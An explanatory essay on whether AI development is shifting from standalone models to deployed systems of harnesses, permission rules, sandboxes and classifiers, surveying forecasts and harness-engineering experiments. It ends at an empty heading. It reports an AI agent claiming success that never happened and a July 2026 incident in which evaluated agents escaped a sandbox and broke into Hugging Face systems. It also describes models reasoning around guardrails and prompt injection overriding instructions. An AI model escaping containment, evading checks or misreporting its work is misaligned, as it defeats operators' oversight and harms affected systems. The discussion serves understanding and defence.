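# Is frontier AI development shifting from standalone models to constrained deployed systems?

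## What separates a model from a deployed system?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a very large neural network that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has trained on text, code and often images. Few people use one directly. In products such as ChatGPT and coding assistants, the model is only one part of the software. Other parts select the text that reaches the model, carry out the actions it proposes, block some of those actions and keep a record. Judging whether development is shifting from the model to the software around it requires a line between the two, and people who build these systems draw that line in different places.

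### The model by itself

A *model* is the trained network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts both the weights and the architecture as the model. The architecture is the exact specification of how the weights combine to turn an input into an output, and the weights cannot compute anything without it.

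Running a model amounts to calling a learned function that maps a context *c* to an output *y* (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). For a language model, the context is text that software has split into tokens, short chunks that each correspond to an integer, and the output is a sequence of new tokens. The main practical limit is that every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for the input and output of one call combined (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026).

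A call to a model ends when the model returns its output. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It can request a command in an agreed format, but other software has to run it. A chatbot appears to remember the last message because the software around the model sends the earlier conversation with each new one.

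Sun and colleagues count a small trained adapter attached to the weights as part of the model, but not the user's prompt, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's prompt), or a database from which the software retrieves documents. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to place because some of them contain their own trained parameters. When discussing regulation, Sun and colleagues treat these filters as components of the system, even where a company sells the whole bundle as a "model".

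### Harness, agent, system

The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tools, keeps its history and determines when it stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the straps that join a draught animal to a cart, through the "test harness" of software engineering, to the programs that grade AI models on benchmarks. Unlike a grading harness, which observes from outside, an agent's harness acts during the work.

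An *agent* is a model and a harness working in a loop of acting and observing until a task ends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) writes this as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. It divides the harness into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying and governing what happens.

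Sources disagree about what a harness includes. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, includes everything besides the weights that makes the agent work. Hugging Face describes a narrower usage, in which the harness is only the code that drives the loop, and the prompts and tool descriptions are the scaffolding. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a harness as essentially a way of managing context, meant to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. Macedo applies the term only to systems that have a loop, a tool interface, active context management, and a control that does not rely on the model following instructions.

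That last condition makes a shift harder to measure. If permission rules belong to the harness, a growing harness could mean that agents can do more or that they are allowed to do less. The separate term *constraint* helps distinguish the two. It means a limit enforced outside the weights on what a model may see, answer or do, whether its code sits inside the harness or elsewhere.

The *deployed system* is everything a user's request passes through: the model, harness, constraints and monitoring. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as files, browsers and databases, and the platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent.

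### One request, start to finish

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's description of the loop inside its coding agent, Claude Code, uses the example of a programmer who opens the agent in a project folder and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

Those six words are a small part of what the model receives. According to Bolin, Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, first sends a system message, the definitions of the available tools, and instructions written for the particular model. It then sends a description of the sandbox and of when to ask the user for permission, any standing user instructions, and the current folder. The request goes last. Claude Code similarly loads a file of project conventions and the opening part of a file of notes from earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

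The model's output is then either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it is a call to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Nothing has happened on the programmer's machine yet. Guo and colleagues write that "a proposal is not an executed action", and most of the machinery that restricts an agent operates between the proposal and its execution.

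Before the harness runs an action the model has requested, it checks the action against permission rules. A developer can approve certain tools in advance, ban others outright, or approve only a narrow class of actions, such as shell commands that begin with `npm`. For other actions, the harness may stop and ask a person. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking anyone. When an action is refused, the harness sends the model a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

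An approved command may run inside a sandbox, which limits the folders it can change and the servers it can contact. In Claude Code the operating system enforces those limits, so they should hold even when hostile text in a file or web page has overridden the model's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A sandbox may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside software to AI applications, must enforce their own limits.

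The test run reports three failures. The harness appends that report to the context and calls the model again. The model is unchanged since the first call, but its input is longer. On the second turn it requests the contents of two files, and on the third it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. A longer job would eventually fill the context window, so harnesses monitor the context's length. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, checks at the end of each cycle whether the context has passed a threshold. Past that point, a harness can compact the history into a summary, which may lose detail from early in the conversation.

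A deployed system may also include software that checks the model as it works. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every input and output passes through them, so the developer can add a *safety classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block them. The developer can refuse a flagged request or use a *fallback*, which sends it to a less capable model. *Monitoring* is the wider practice of reviewing a model's reasoning and actions, by machine or by people, during a task or afterwards. Reviewing them afterwards requires a record, such as the file on the user's machine where Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result. Liu treats stored histories of this kind as an audit log as well as a debugging aid.

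The loop ends when the model gives an answer without a tool call, here a statement that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass. The run took four turns, three of them with tool calls. A cap on tool-using turns can end the loop earlier. A limit of two would have stopped this agent before it edited anything, though Anthropic's developer toolkit sets no cap by default. The loop can end whether or not the repair works. The second test run is the evidence that it does, and a harness can require such a check. Macedo's main reason for wanting controls that do not depend on what the model reports is that an agent may report a success that never happened.

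### Parts that enable and parts that restrict

Some parts of a deployed system help the model do more work. Tools turn its text into actions, and memory carries notes from one session to the next. The main agent can also give part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works in its own context window and returns a summary, so the details do not fill the main agent's window. Checks let the agent find mistakes while it can still correct them.

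Permission rules, isolation and safety classifiers are meant to limit what a system does. Access tiers limit which customers can use a model or some of its abilities. An instruction in the prompt, such as "Never touch the production database", is weaker than any of these and is not a constraint, because it is only more text for the model to process and compaction may drop it. A rule that denies the connection to the database works whatever the model produces.

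A single part of a system can both restrict an agent and help it work, and the sandbox is the clearest case. Without one, a cautious harness repeatedly asks the user to approve commands. Anthropic warns that these repeated approvals keep the agent waiting and may lead people to pay less attention to what they are approving. A sandbox blocks some actions entirely, which lets the agent do the rest with far fewer interruptions. Tests also serve both purposes, since they can help an agent find its error and block a change that fails. Liu goes further and presents constraint as a condition of capability, arguing that an agent with scoped permissions and a way to recover from errors can be more dependable than a stronger model without them.

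That is plausible for long tasks, where one destructive command can ruin hours of work. But it doesn't show that constraints are generally worth their drawbacks. A classifier can block a legitimate question, and a deny rule may forbid the one command that would have fixed the bug. So each part needs separate assessments of how it affects the tasks an agent can finish and the actions it can take.

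### What "standalone" can still mean

Taken literally, a standalone model is hardly a product. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission reasons that an AI agent will typically count as a system because it usually has an interface. Even the ChatGPT of November 2022, which McAteer calls "a brain in a vat" because it had no tools or search, came with a chat window.

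The closest thing to a standalone model is a file of weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer cannot enforce constraints on later use. OpenAI released two such models with its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which it did not call a system card because other people would build and maintain the systems around the models. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not revoke access after release. Yet even these weights were shaped for use with a harness. OpenAI trained the models to use a browser and run Python code, published basic reference harnesses for those tools, and warned that the models need a particular message format to perform at their best.

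A developer can also pay per call to use a provider's model with no tools and no loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats this as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call its model once and takes no external action. Such a call has almost no harness to extend the model's capabilities, but the provider's classifiers and access rules can still restrict its use. A user who downloads a model's weights can do the reverse, building an elaborate harness without imposing any constraints.

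Company labels are a weak guide to the difference between a model and a deployed system. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI switched from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still uses "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, but the document describes product-level safety filtering.

### Three meanings of "shift"

The question of a shift is partly about where capability gains come from. When this year's agent finishes tasks that last year's could not, the cause may be new weights, a better harness or a better fit between them. To separate these, a researcher can hold the model fixed and change the harness, or the reverse. Because results vary by chance, the comparison also needs *reruns*, in which the same model in the same harness attempts the same tasks again, to show whether a small gain is more than chance variation. Gains are even harder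 to attribute when there is *absorption*, in which a model learns in training to do what its harness used to do for it. In 2022 developers used prompts to make models follow a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, and labs have since trained much of that behaviour into the weights. A gain that began in the harness can therefore later become a property of the model.

Another meaning concerns what labs sell and release. A company can publish weights, sell API access to a model, or offer a finished agent that works only with its own models, and it can limit some of these to selected customers. The choice may be commercial, so a lab could sell only complete agents even if nearly all its progress came from larger training runs.

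The remaining meaning concerns where limits on behaviour are enforced. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which puts the limit in the weights, and they can add constraints and monitoring outside the model. The balance between the two could change even if capability still came from the same source. For instance, if models kept absorbing the harness's functions for years, an agent's harness might shrink to a short loop and a shell, while the permission rules, sandbox and classifiers around it multiplied.

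## Who says development is shifting, and who disagrees?

Engineers and researchers were arguing about models and the systems around them before ChatGPT existed. Some expect most gains to come from what people build around a model, while others expect better models to make that work obsolete. A third group expects capability to move into the model while the limits on its behaviour stay outside. Many of them sell models, harnesses or infrastructure, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely.

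### The case for systems

In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that the best AI results were increasingly coming from systems with multiple interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a retriever that looks up documents, or outside tools. They called these compound AI systems. Their examples included AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them, and AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a symbolic engine that checked its deductions.

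Their main reason was speed and cost. They asked readers to suppose that the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%, and engineers can often revise such a system much faster than they can train a new model. Another reason was that training fixes what a model knows, so an application has to look up current information. It also needs access controls if it must answer only from the files a particular employee may open. Developers can also control a system more tightly, for instance by filtering its output, whereas it is hard to guarantee through training that a model will avoid a given behaviour. Finally, a single model has a fixed quality and price, but applications have different budgets. A code-completion tool needs to be cheap,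 while a client who wants a correct legal opinion would pay for far more computation than one answer uses.

The contest figures are hypothetical, and the choice of task favours systems. Generating a million candidate programs is useful because tests can reject most of the wrong ones, but no such test can pick out the right legal opinion from a thousand.

Zaharia and colleagues also gave usage figures from Databricks, a company that sells software for building AI applications: 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval, and 30% used multi-step chains. These figures predate the spread of coding agents, and they cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. The definition of a compound system is also broad enough to include a chatbot that looks up a single document, and nearly every AI product of 2026 meets it. Zaharia and colleagues predicted that such systems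 would remain a leading paradigm as models improved. By this definition they were right, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the system.

They asked whether ordinary code or the model should decide the sequence of steps. The answer has since become clearer, at least for coding, where agents such as Claude Code let the model decide. These agents are still compound systems, but the model now determines the sequence that programmers used to write in code.

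### Harness engineering and its sellers

In 2026 the argument returned under the name "harness engineering". *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) credits the term to Viv Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, and argues that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* claims that the harness shapes outcomes "just as much as the model itself". *The Harness Is the Product* (2026), by someone who builds AI products at Red Hat, goes further and denies that the model is the product.

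Osmani's comparison is weaker than it sounds. A harness that loses files or cuts off the context can make any model fail, so a bad harness can make a great model perform badly even if all competent harnesses perform about equally well. The useful comparison is between a good harness and a plain one that works.

Several companies have a commercial interest in this shift. Traefik's *Harness Engineering vs Platform Engineering* (2026) relays LangChain's report of a 13.7-point benchmark gain with the model held fixed, and notes that Cursor, which sells a coding agent, now offers its harness as a kit for other developers. In *The harness is a product*, Geraldo (2026), writing for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the harness the platform on which agentic engineering depends. *The best way to define a harness is as a “situated agent”* (2026) reports that Databricks has released Omnigent,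 a "meta-harness" that calls on Claude Code, Codex and other agents.

People who benefit from a claim may still be right, and companies that sell models make similar claims. An Anthropic engineer reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) that colleagues' work on prompts and harnesses raised Claude's performance well above its baseline. But Anthropic also sells a harness, Claude Code, which Beckett (2026) counts among the leading ones, all of them proprietary. Beckett also blames Google's weak position in coding agents on its harness rather than the quality of its models.

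Messer (2026) makes a different argument based on bargaining power in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*. He says the best open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones at a much lower price, so a company should treat models as a commodity and coordinate thirty or fifty specialised ones. He warns against repeating what happened with databases, where companies could move standard SQL code to any supplier, but decades of business logic written in Oracle's own dialect tied them to Oracle. Messer, who promotes several of his own companies in the article, may well be right about lock-in, but a harness can be worth owning for that reason even if it adds nothing to what the model can do.

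### Drexler's bounded services

An older argument for systems came from AI safety research. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objected to the common picture of highly advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a goal. It instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. In this model, agents are one class of product, and general capability comes from the collection as a whole, so nobody has to build a single general agent to obtain it.

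Drexler's argument depends on separating development from use. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, but its task ends when it has translated the text, and it does not need to be able to improve itself. Its developers can therefore keep it stable, test it before release, and train its successor elsewhere on data from many deployed copies. AI can still speed up AI research, through many tools that build other tools, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that general agents would "offer no compelling value", because a collection of services able to produce new services would already do what people wanted from such an agent. Drexler also predicted that competition would push people to give AI tactical control, where speed matters, but would give them little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

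Some of Drexler's account describes 2026 well. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release and train the next version separately. Drexler also suggested restricting information and resources at a system's boundaries, which is close to what *constraint* means here. The specialised parts look different, though, because a single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and much of the specialisation is in the prompts, tools and permissions around it. Drexler's theory allows for task-focused agents, such as a coding agent that fixes one bug, but it fits an agent with standing access to someone's email and bank account much less well.

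### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the opposing case and lists Drexler's report as a contrary view. A "tool AI" in this debate supplies information and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal Gwern was answering, gave Google Maps as an example. It suggests a route, and the user decides whether to drive it.

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If human approval takes a fraction *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example of a person overseeing a trading algorithm, *h* is one half, so the process can run at most twice as fast. As the AI improves, human approval accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a competitor gains more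 by removing it.

The other half of the argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run should learn more than one that passively receives its inputs. An agent can also choose to answer without acting, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

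Gwern argues for autonomy without settling whether the ability behind it comes from the weights or the harness. Adding tools, memory and a loop makes a system more of an agent without changing the model. Constraints are compatible with this argument, because the delay comes from waiting for a person, and automatic deny rules and sandboxes cause very little of it. The argument is therefore much stronger against requiring approval for every command than against blocking a network connection. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will persist.

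### The bitter lesson and absorption

People who doubt the value of elaborate harnesses can draw on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers who built an understanding of chess into their programs lost to massive search in 1997. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and a more general method did better.

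A harness might have one agent plan, another write code and a third review it, always in that order. This sequence reflects an engineer's idea of how to do the work. If Sutton's pattern holds, it will help today's model but hinder a later one.

But Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and a harness can use both. AlphaCode 2 searched by using software to call the model repeatedly, producing a million candidate programs. Zaharia and colleagues describe DSPy, a framework that automatically tunes a system's prompts and examples to raise a chosen score, which is a kind of learning outside the model's weights. So the bitter lesson applies much less to the parts of a harness that run more attempts and check the results than to the parts that prescribe how a model should reason. It also gives no useful estimate of when a new model will make a workflow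 unnecessary, and the workflow may have paid for itself several times by then.

McAteer uses the general pattern to forecast how agents will develop. In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT put models in charge of long tasks before the models were ready. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and running it in a loop does not by itself correct the errors. McAteer says Claude Code could return control of the loop to the model in 2025 because models had become reliable enough. Labs then began training models inside their harnesses. The models absorbed some of the harness's functions, engineers deleted the redundant parts, and the cycle started again. McAteer expects coordination between agents, tool selection and memory to be among the next functions that models absorb.

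In this forecast, the part that remains deals with people: permissions, identity, trust, and making the agent's work understandable. McAteer predicts that by August 2027 every company building agentic AI will ship a set of rules for when an agent may interrupt its user and which decisions need approval. This prediction at least has a date, but because it covers "every company", one exception would make it false.

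Harness builders accept that absorption happens. *Agent Harness*, an online guide that follows Trivedy's account, describes a similar cycle in which engineers find a useful component and labs then train models with it in place. The two sides disagree about whether engineers will keep finding new components worth adding. McAteer points out that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. According to Rift Dispatch, Harrison Chase of LangChain points to the roughly half a million lines of harness code that Claude Code reportedly contains. Both figures can be correct, because a prompt is only a small part of a harness, but neither measures how much the harness improves the agent's work.

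Models also can't absorb everything. A model can be trained to know when to search the web, but it still has to search to find news published after its training. It can learn to write good tests, but it still needs a computer to run them. The "fresh data" argument of 2024 therefore still holds, though the software that remains outside the model could be quite thin.

### Capability inside, permission outside

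Shaket (2026) argues that capabilities move into the model, while infrastructure must enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy. The article, *Agent harness engineering: Why better models need stronger harnesses*, written with Mark Vaykhansky for Red Hat, opens with an incident in July 2026, when agents that a frontier lab was evaluating escaped their sandbox, went online and broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems.

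The reason to enforce limits outside the model is that its inputs or its own reasoning can lead it to take actions its operators never foresaw. Red Hat, in announcing a sandboxing feature for its own AI platform, argues that the operating system's kernel should impose the limits because a model can reason its way around guardrails built at the model layer. McAteer, whose essay presents no such product, reaches a similar conclusion: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." If the agent alone decides whether to respect a limit, nothing outside the agent enforces it.

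This seems right, but "must" is a recommendation. It doesn't show that companies will follow it, especially where a restriction slows them down. The sandbox in the July incident was an external limit, and it failed. That supports building better isolation but doesn't show that isolation will be enough.

Some limits also require judgement. A network rule can block a server, but it cannot detect whether an email to an approved address gives away a secret. Developers leave such decisions to safety classifiers, which are themselves trained models and can make the same sorts of mistakes as the agent. A separate classifier still helps, because an attack that misleads the agent may not work on the classifier. But relying on classifiers makes the division between capability in the model and enforcement in ordinary software less clear.

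The harness has no settled definition, as Floridi notes in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), and this adds to the confusion. Shaket's claim that better models need stronger harnesses makes sense only if enforcement is part of the harness, but another Red Hat article puts the sandbox in a separate layer. McAteer can therefore predict that the harness will shrink, and Shaket that it will get stronger, while both expect nearly the same system.

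### Where the forecasts diverge

*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that harness changes that help one model often help a newer one less, do nothing for it, or make it worse. We would expect this from Sutton's argument. But it is equally compatible with the case for systems, as long as engineers replace each obsolete part with something that helps the new model. The system can then outperform the bare model every year, even if every part is replaced within two years.

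A little notation makes the difference clear. Let Mₜ be the best model of year *t*, Hₜ the best harness that engineers can build for it, and H₀ a minimal harness with a loop and a shell. If S is the score on a set of hard tasks, the harness's contribution in that year is

G(t) = S(Mₜ, Hₜ) − S(Mₜ, H₀).

Testing next year's model in this year's harness measures S(Mₜ₊₁, Hₜ) − S(Mₜ₊₁, H₀), not G(t+1). That difference can fall to zero even if G(t+1) is no smaller than G(t), because engineers will have built a new harness by then.

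The harness engineers' position implies that G will stay large. McAteer's and Shaket's imply that it will shrink as models absorb more, though both expect permissions to remain outside the weights. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) offers some early support for shrinkage. It found that several of the strongest models lost little when moved from their own harness to a generic one, although a generic harness is not necessarily minimal. The forecasts differ on how G will change from one generation of models to the next if engineers rebuild the harness each time and leave the constraints unchanged.

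## How can software around a model make it more capable?

A harness can raise a model's score only by supplying something the model lacks when it has just a loop and a shell. Most known ways of doing this are simple, such as finding evidence the model would have missed, keeping a record it would have lost, or letting it try again after a mistake. Researchers have measured several of these effects separately. They have also had AI models design whole harnesses, which produced large gains in some experiments but not in others.

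### Finding and keeping the right information

The software around a model, called a harness, can make a tool more useful by improving the results it returns. With a search tool, the model writes the query, but the harness can edit that query and choose how many documents to return. In *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the harness around Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With the weights fixed, the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer rose from 26.88% to 60.61%. Training the weights under the original harness improved retrieval only modestly.

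*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) traced one such gain to a single search query. Answering the question required knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness restated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never reached the text about George Litto that contained the missing fact. A revised harness searched for the name found in the first round. It reached the text in 125 of 128 attempts, and the same model then answered correctly in 122.

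The interface an agent acts through also affects what it can do. A shell lets an agent write its own tools as code, as *Agent Harness* points out, so developers don't have to foresee every action. When a tool result is very long, a harness can also keep the start and end in the context and save the rest to a file, where the agent can look it up.

Giving a model less text can improve its performance because extra context may distract it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses for sorting texts into categories. Their best harness added 11,400 tokens of context and reached an average accuracy of 48.6%, while ACE, a strong hand-designed harness, added 50,800 tokens and reached 40.9%. They also found that showing the model every available labelled example instead of 32 lowered accuracy on seven of nine other datasets.

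The value of stored notes depends on what they preserve. Lee and colleagues had an agent improve a harness and varied what it could read about earlier attempts. With only the code and scores, its median proposal reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding written summaries raised this to just 34.9%, but with complete logs it reached 50.0%. The summaries had apparently dropped details the agent needed to work out why attempts had failed. This was only one task, but it suggests that relying too heavily on compaction is risky.

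### Splitting a task and checking the parts

A harness can also split a job into parts and give the model only the material each part needs. This makes each call easier and produces intermediate results that other software can check. How much those checks help depends on the model's reliability and the length of the task.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any uncorrected error is fatal. The task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, which for 20 steps at 95% is the 36% that McAteer cited against early agents. Now add a checker that catches a fraction *c* of the errors and never rejects a correct step. If the model gets one retry after each error caught, with the same chance of success as before, the probability of getting a step right becomes

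*p* + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *p*.

Raising this to the power *n* gives the success rate for the whole task:

| Steps | Reliability per step | No checker | Catches half the errors | Catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 36% | 98% |

On the 20-step task, a perfect checker adds 59 percentage points for the weaker model and only 18 for the stronger one. Over 200 steps, it adds 85 points for the stronger model. Better models therefore need less checking on the same work, but may need more if people give them longer jobs. Consistent with this, *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that an automatic search for better harnesses helped most on long agent tasks and less on short coding problems that the model could nearly always solve.

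The example overstates how much a checker helps, because a model that fails a step by misunderstanding the problem will probably fail the retry too. If retries succeed only half the time, the perfect checker's 95% in the first row drops to 60%. The example also understates how well unaided models do, since they sometimes notice an error several steps later and undo it. Some work, like the legal opinion mentioned earlier, has no reliable checker.

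In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) measured how much a perfect checker helps on a very simple task. They trained a tiny model to write strings of 64 correctly nested brackets. Whenever the checker flagged an error, the harness deleted the last four brackets and the model continued from there. When the mix of bracket types was unfamiliar, this raised the share of valid strings from 65.0% to 87.3%.

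### Sampling several answers

A harness can have the model make several attempts instead of repairing one. If each attempt is right with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. At *q* = 30%, ten attempts would include a correct answer 97% of the time. The harness still has to identify that answer by running a test, taking a vote or asking the model to merge the candidates.

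In practice the gains are much smaller. Gai and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-1.7B, which solved about 31% of them in one attempt. Their harness sampled 64 solutions to each problem and had the model merge them in groups of four until one remained. This took 85 model calls per problem and raised accuracy to 43.6%. Under the simple formula, at least one of the 64 solutions would almost always be correct. But a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and merging can discard a correct solution that most of the others contradict.

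Sampling more from a model can be worth the extra computation. Gai and colleagues cite a result for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built to write olympiad proofs. Its own harness raised its score from 40.0% to 56.9% while using about 22 times as many tokens. When Gai and colleagues tried smaller harnesses on 300 other problems, those with five to seven calls gave no clear gain, and only one with 40 calls gave a clear improvement.

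### What a harness can compute that its model cannot

Checks and repeated attempts compensate for a model's mistakes. Gai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a harness can solve a problem that the model inside it can't solve alone, even if the model never makes a mistake.

The problem is to determine whether a map of one-way connections among *N* points contains a route from point *s* to point *t*. Inside the harness, the model only looks up whether one point connects directly to another. The harness runs a breadth-first search. It starts at *s*, uses the model to find which unvisited points are directly reachable from there, adds them to its list, and repeats from those points until it finds nothing new. This takes at most *N*² model calls and memory proportional to *N*.

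Without the harness, the model receives the whole map and must answer after a short chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The proof that it can't always do so has three parts:

- Earlier work showed that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that can take majority votes.
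- A chain of thought does not get the model out of this class if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. So few chains of that length exist that a circuit could test all of them at once, with just two more layers.
- Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. A model in TC⁰ that solved every case of it would place all of NL inside TC⁰, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false but have not proved.

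The result therefore depends on that conjecture. It also compares very unequal amounts of work. A map of 1,000 points has a million entries, so the harness may make up to a million calls, while a chain of thought equal to the logarithm of the input would be about 20 tokens long. The theorem also covers chains that are any fixed multiple of that length, but not chains that grow much faster with the input, and current reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens. It is about whether a model can solve every case as maps get larger, not how often the model would fail on ordinary maps. If the conjecture holds, the theorem shows that a long sequence of dependent steps can do things that a short one cannot, but it doesn't require those steps to happen outside the model.

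### Whether a model can learn the strategy

Gai and colleagues tried to get a model to absorb the harness's work, which would make the harness unnecessary. They recorded complete runs of a harness and trained a "student" model to write out such runs by itself. Students the same size as the model in the harness never matched the harness on the bracket task or on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, when the harness used an elaborate search. More data and longer training barely helped. In competition mathematics, the student levelled off near 36%, while the harness reached 43.6%.

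Using a larger student narrowed the gap. In mathematics, a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the harness, while one with 1.7 billion did not, although a larger model is probably better at mathematics to begin with. In Sokoban, even the largest students did worse than one of the search methods. A simpler strategy also helped. Students could learn the rule of deleting four brackets and trying again without needing more parameters, at least for familiar kinds of strings.

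The third change was a longer chain of thought, which Gai and colleagues tested on arithmetic problems with 20 operations. A model that had learned to write out only some of the steps did far worse alone than with a harness. Once it wrote out 19 of the 20 steps, its accuracy alone jumped to match its accuracy with the harness.

These students learned only by imitating transcripts, and another training method might teach them a shorter route to the same answers. Even if the results hold for other methods, later models could still absorb an elaborate search, because labs can make them larger and train them to reason for longer. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that a model can absorb such a search without either change.

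### Harnesses designed by other models

Engineers usually find these improvements by reading logs and adjusting code. Lee and colleagues automated this work with Meta-Harness, which changes the harness but not the model inside it. In each round, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses, proposes an explanation for their failures, and writes new candidates. Other software then tests the candidates on a set of search tasks and stores the results for the next round. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

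The new harness beat ACE by an average of 7.7 points in text classification, though the difference varied by dataset. Its accuracy at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions was 45%, compared with 29% for ACE, but on a chemistry dataset it scored 14% to ACE's 16%. On the nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% to ACE's 70.2%.

For mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a method for fetching similar problems and their solutions from a collection of more than 500,000. On 200 olympiad-level problems, this raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, and four of those models had not been used in the search for the method. But ordinary keyword retrieval alone produced most of that gain, and GPT-5.4-mini improved by only 1.6 points.

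The evidence from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is the weakest. With Opus 4.6, the discovered harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two harnesses the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to test it. They checked the code for task-specific text, but that check can miss subtler tuning to the tasks.

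Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked whether a strong model could pass on its ability to a weaker one by building a harness for it. They used four benchmarks that test reasoning about what other people know, believe and want. Each builder received 195 labelled questions and could write any software around GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% unaided. Over 57 runs with various builders, the average rose to 76.3%, and the best harness, built by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness.

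Much of this improvement came from bypassing the weaker model. The builders noticed regularities in the questions and wrote ordinary code that answered many of them directly. Harnesses that answered more questions in code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), and one scored 87.9% without sending the model any questions. The system outperformed GPT-5.4 on these tests, but it would be misleading to say that GPT-5.4-mini had learned to reason better. The comparison also favours the smaller model, since GPT-5.4 had neither a harness nor the labelled examples.

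A strong builder helped but was not essential. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harness, its average rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the coding environment. Gemini-3.5-flash had less room to improve. Its average rose from 76.1% unaided to 87.1%, almost entirely because of one benchmark whose questions were easy to answer with rules. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the harness lowered Gemini-3.5-flash's score.

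### Where the gains failed to appear

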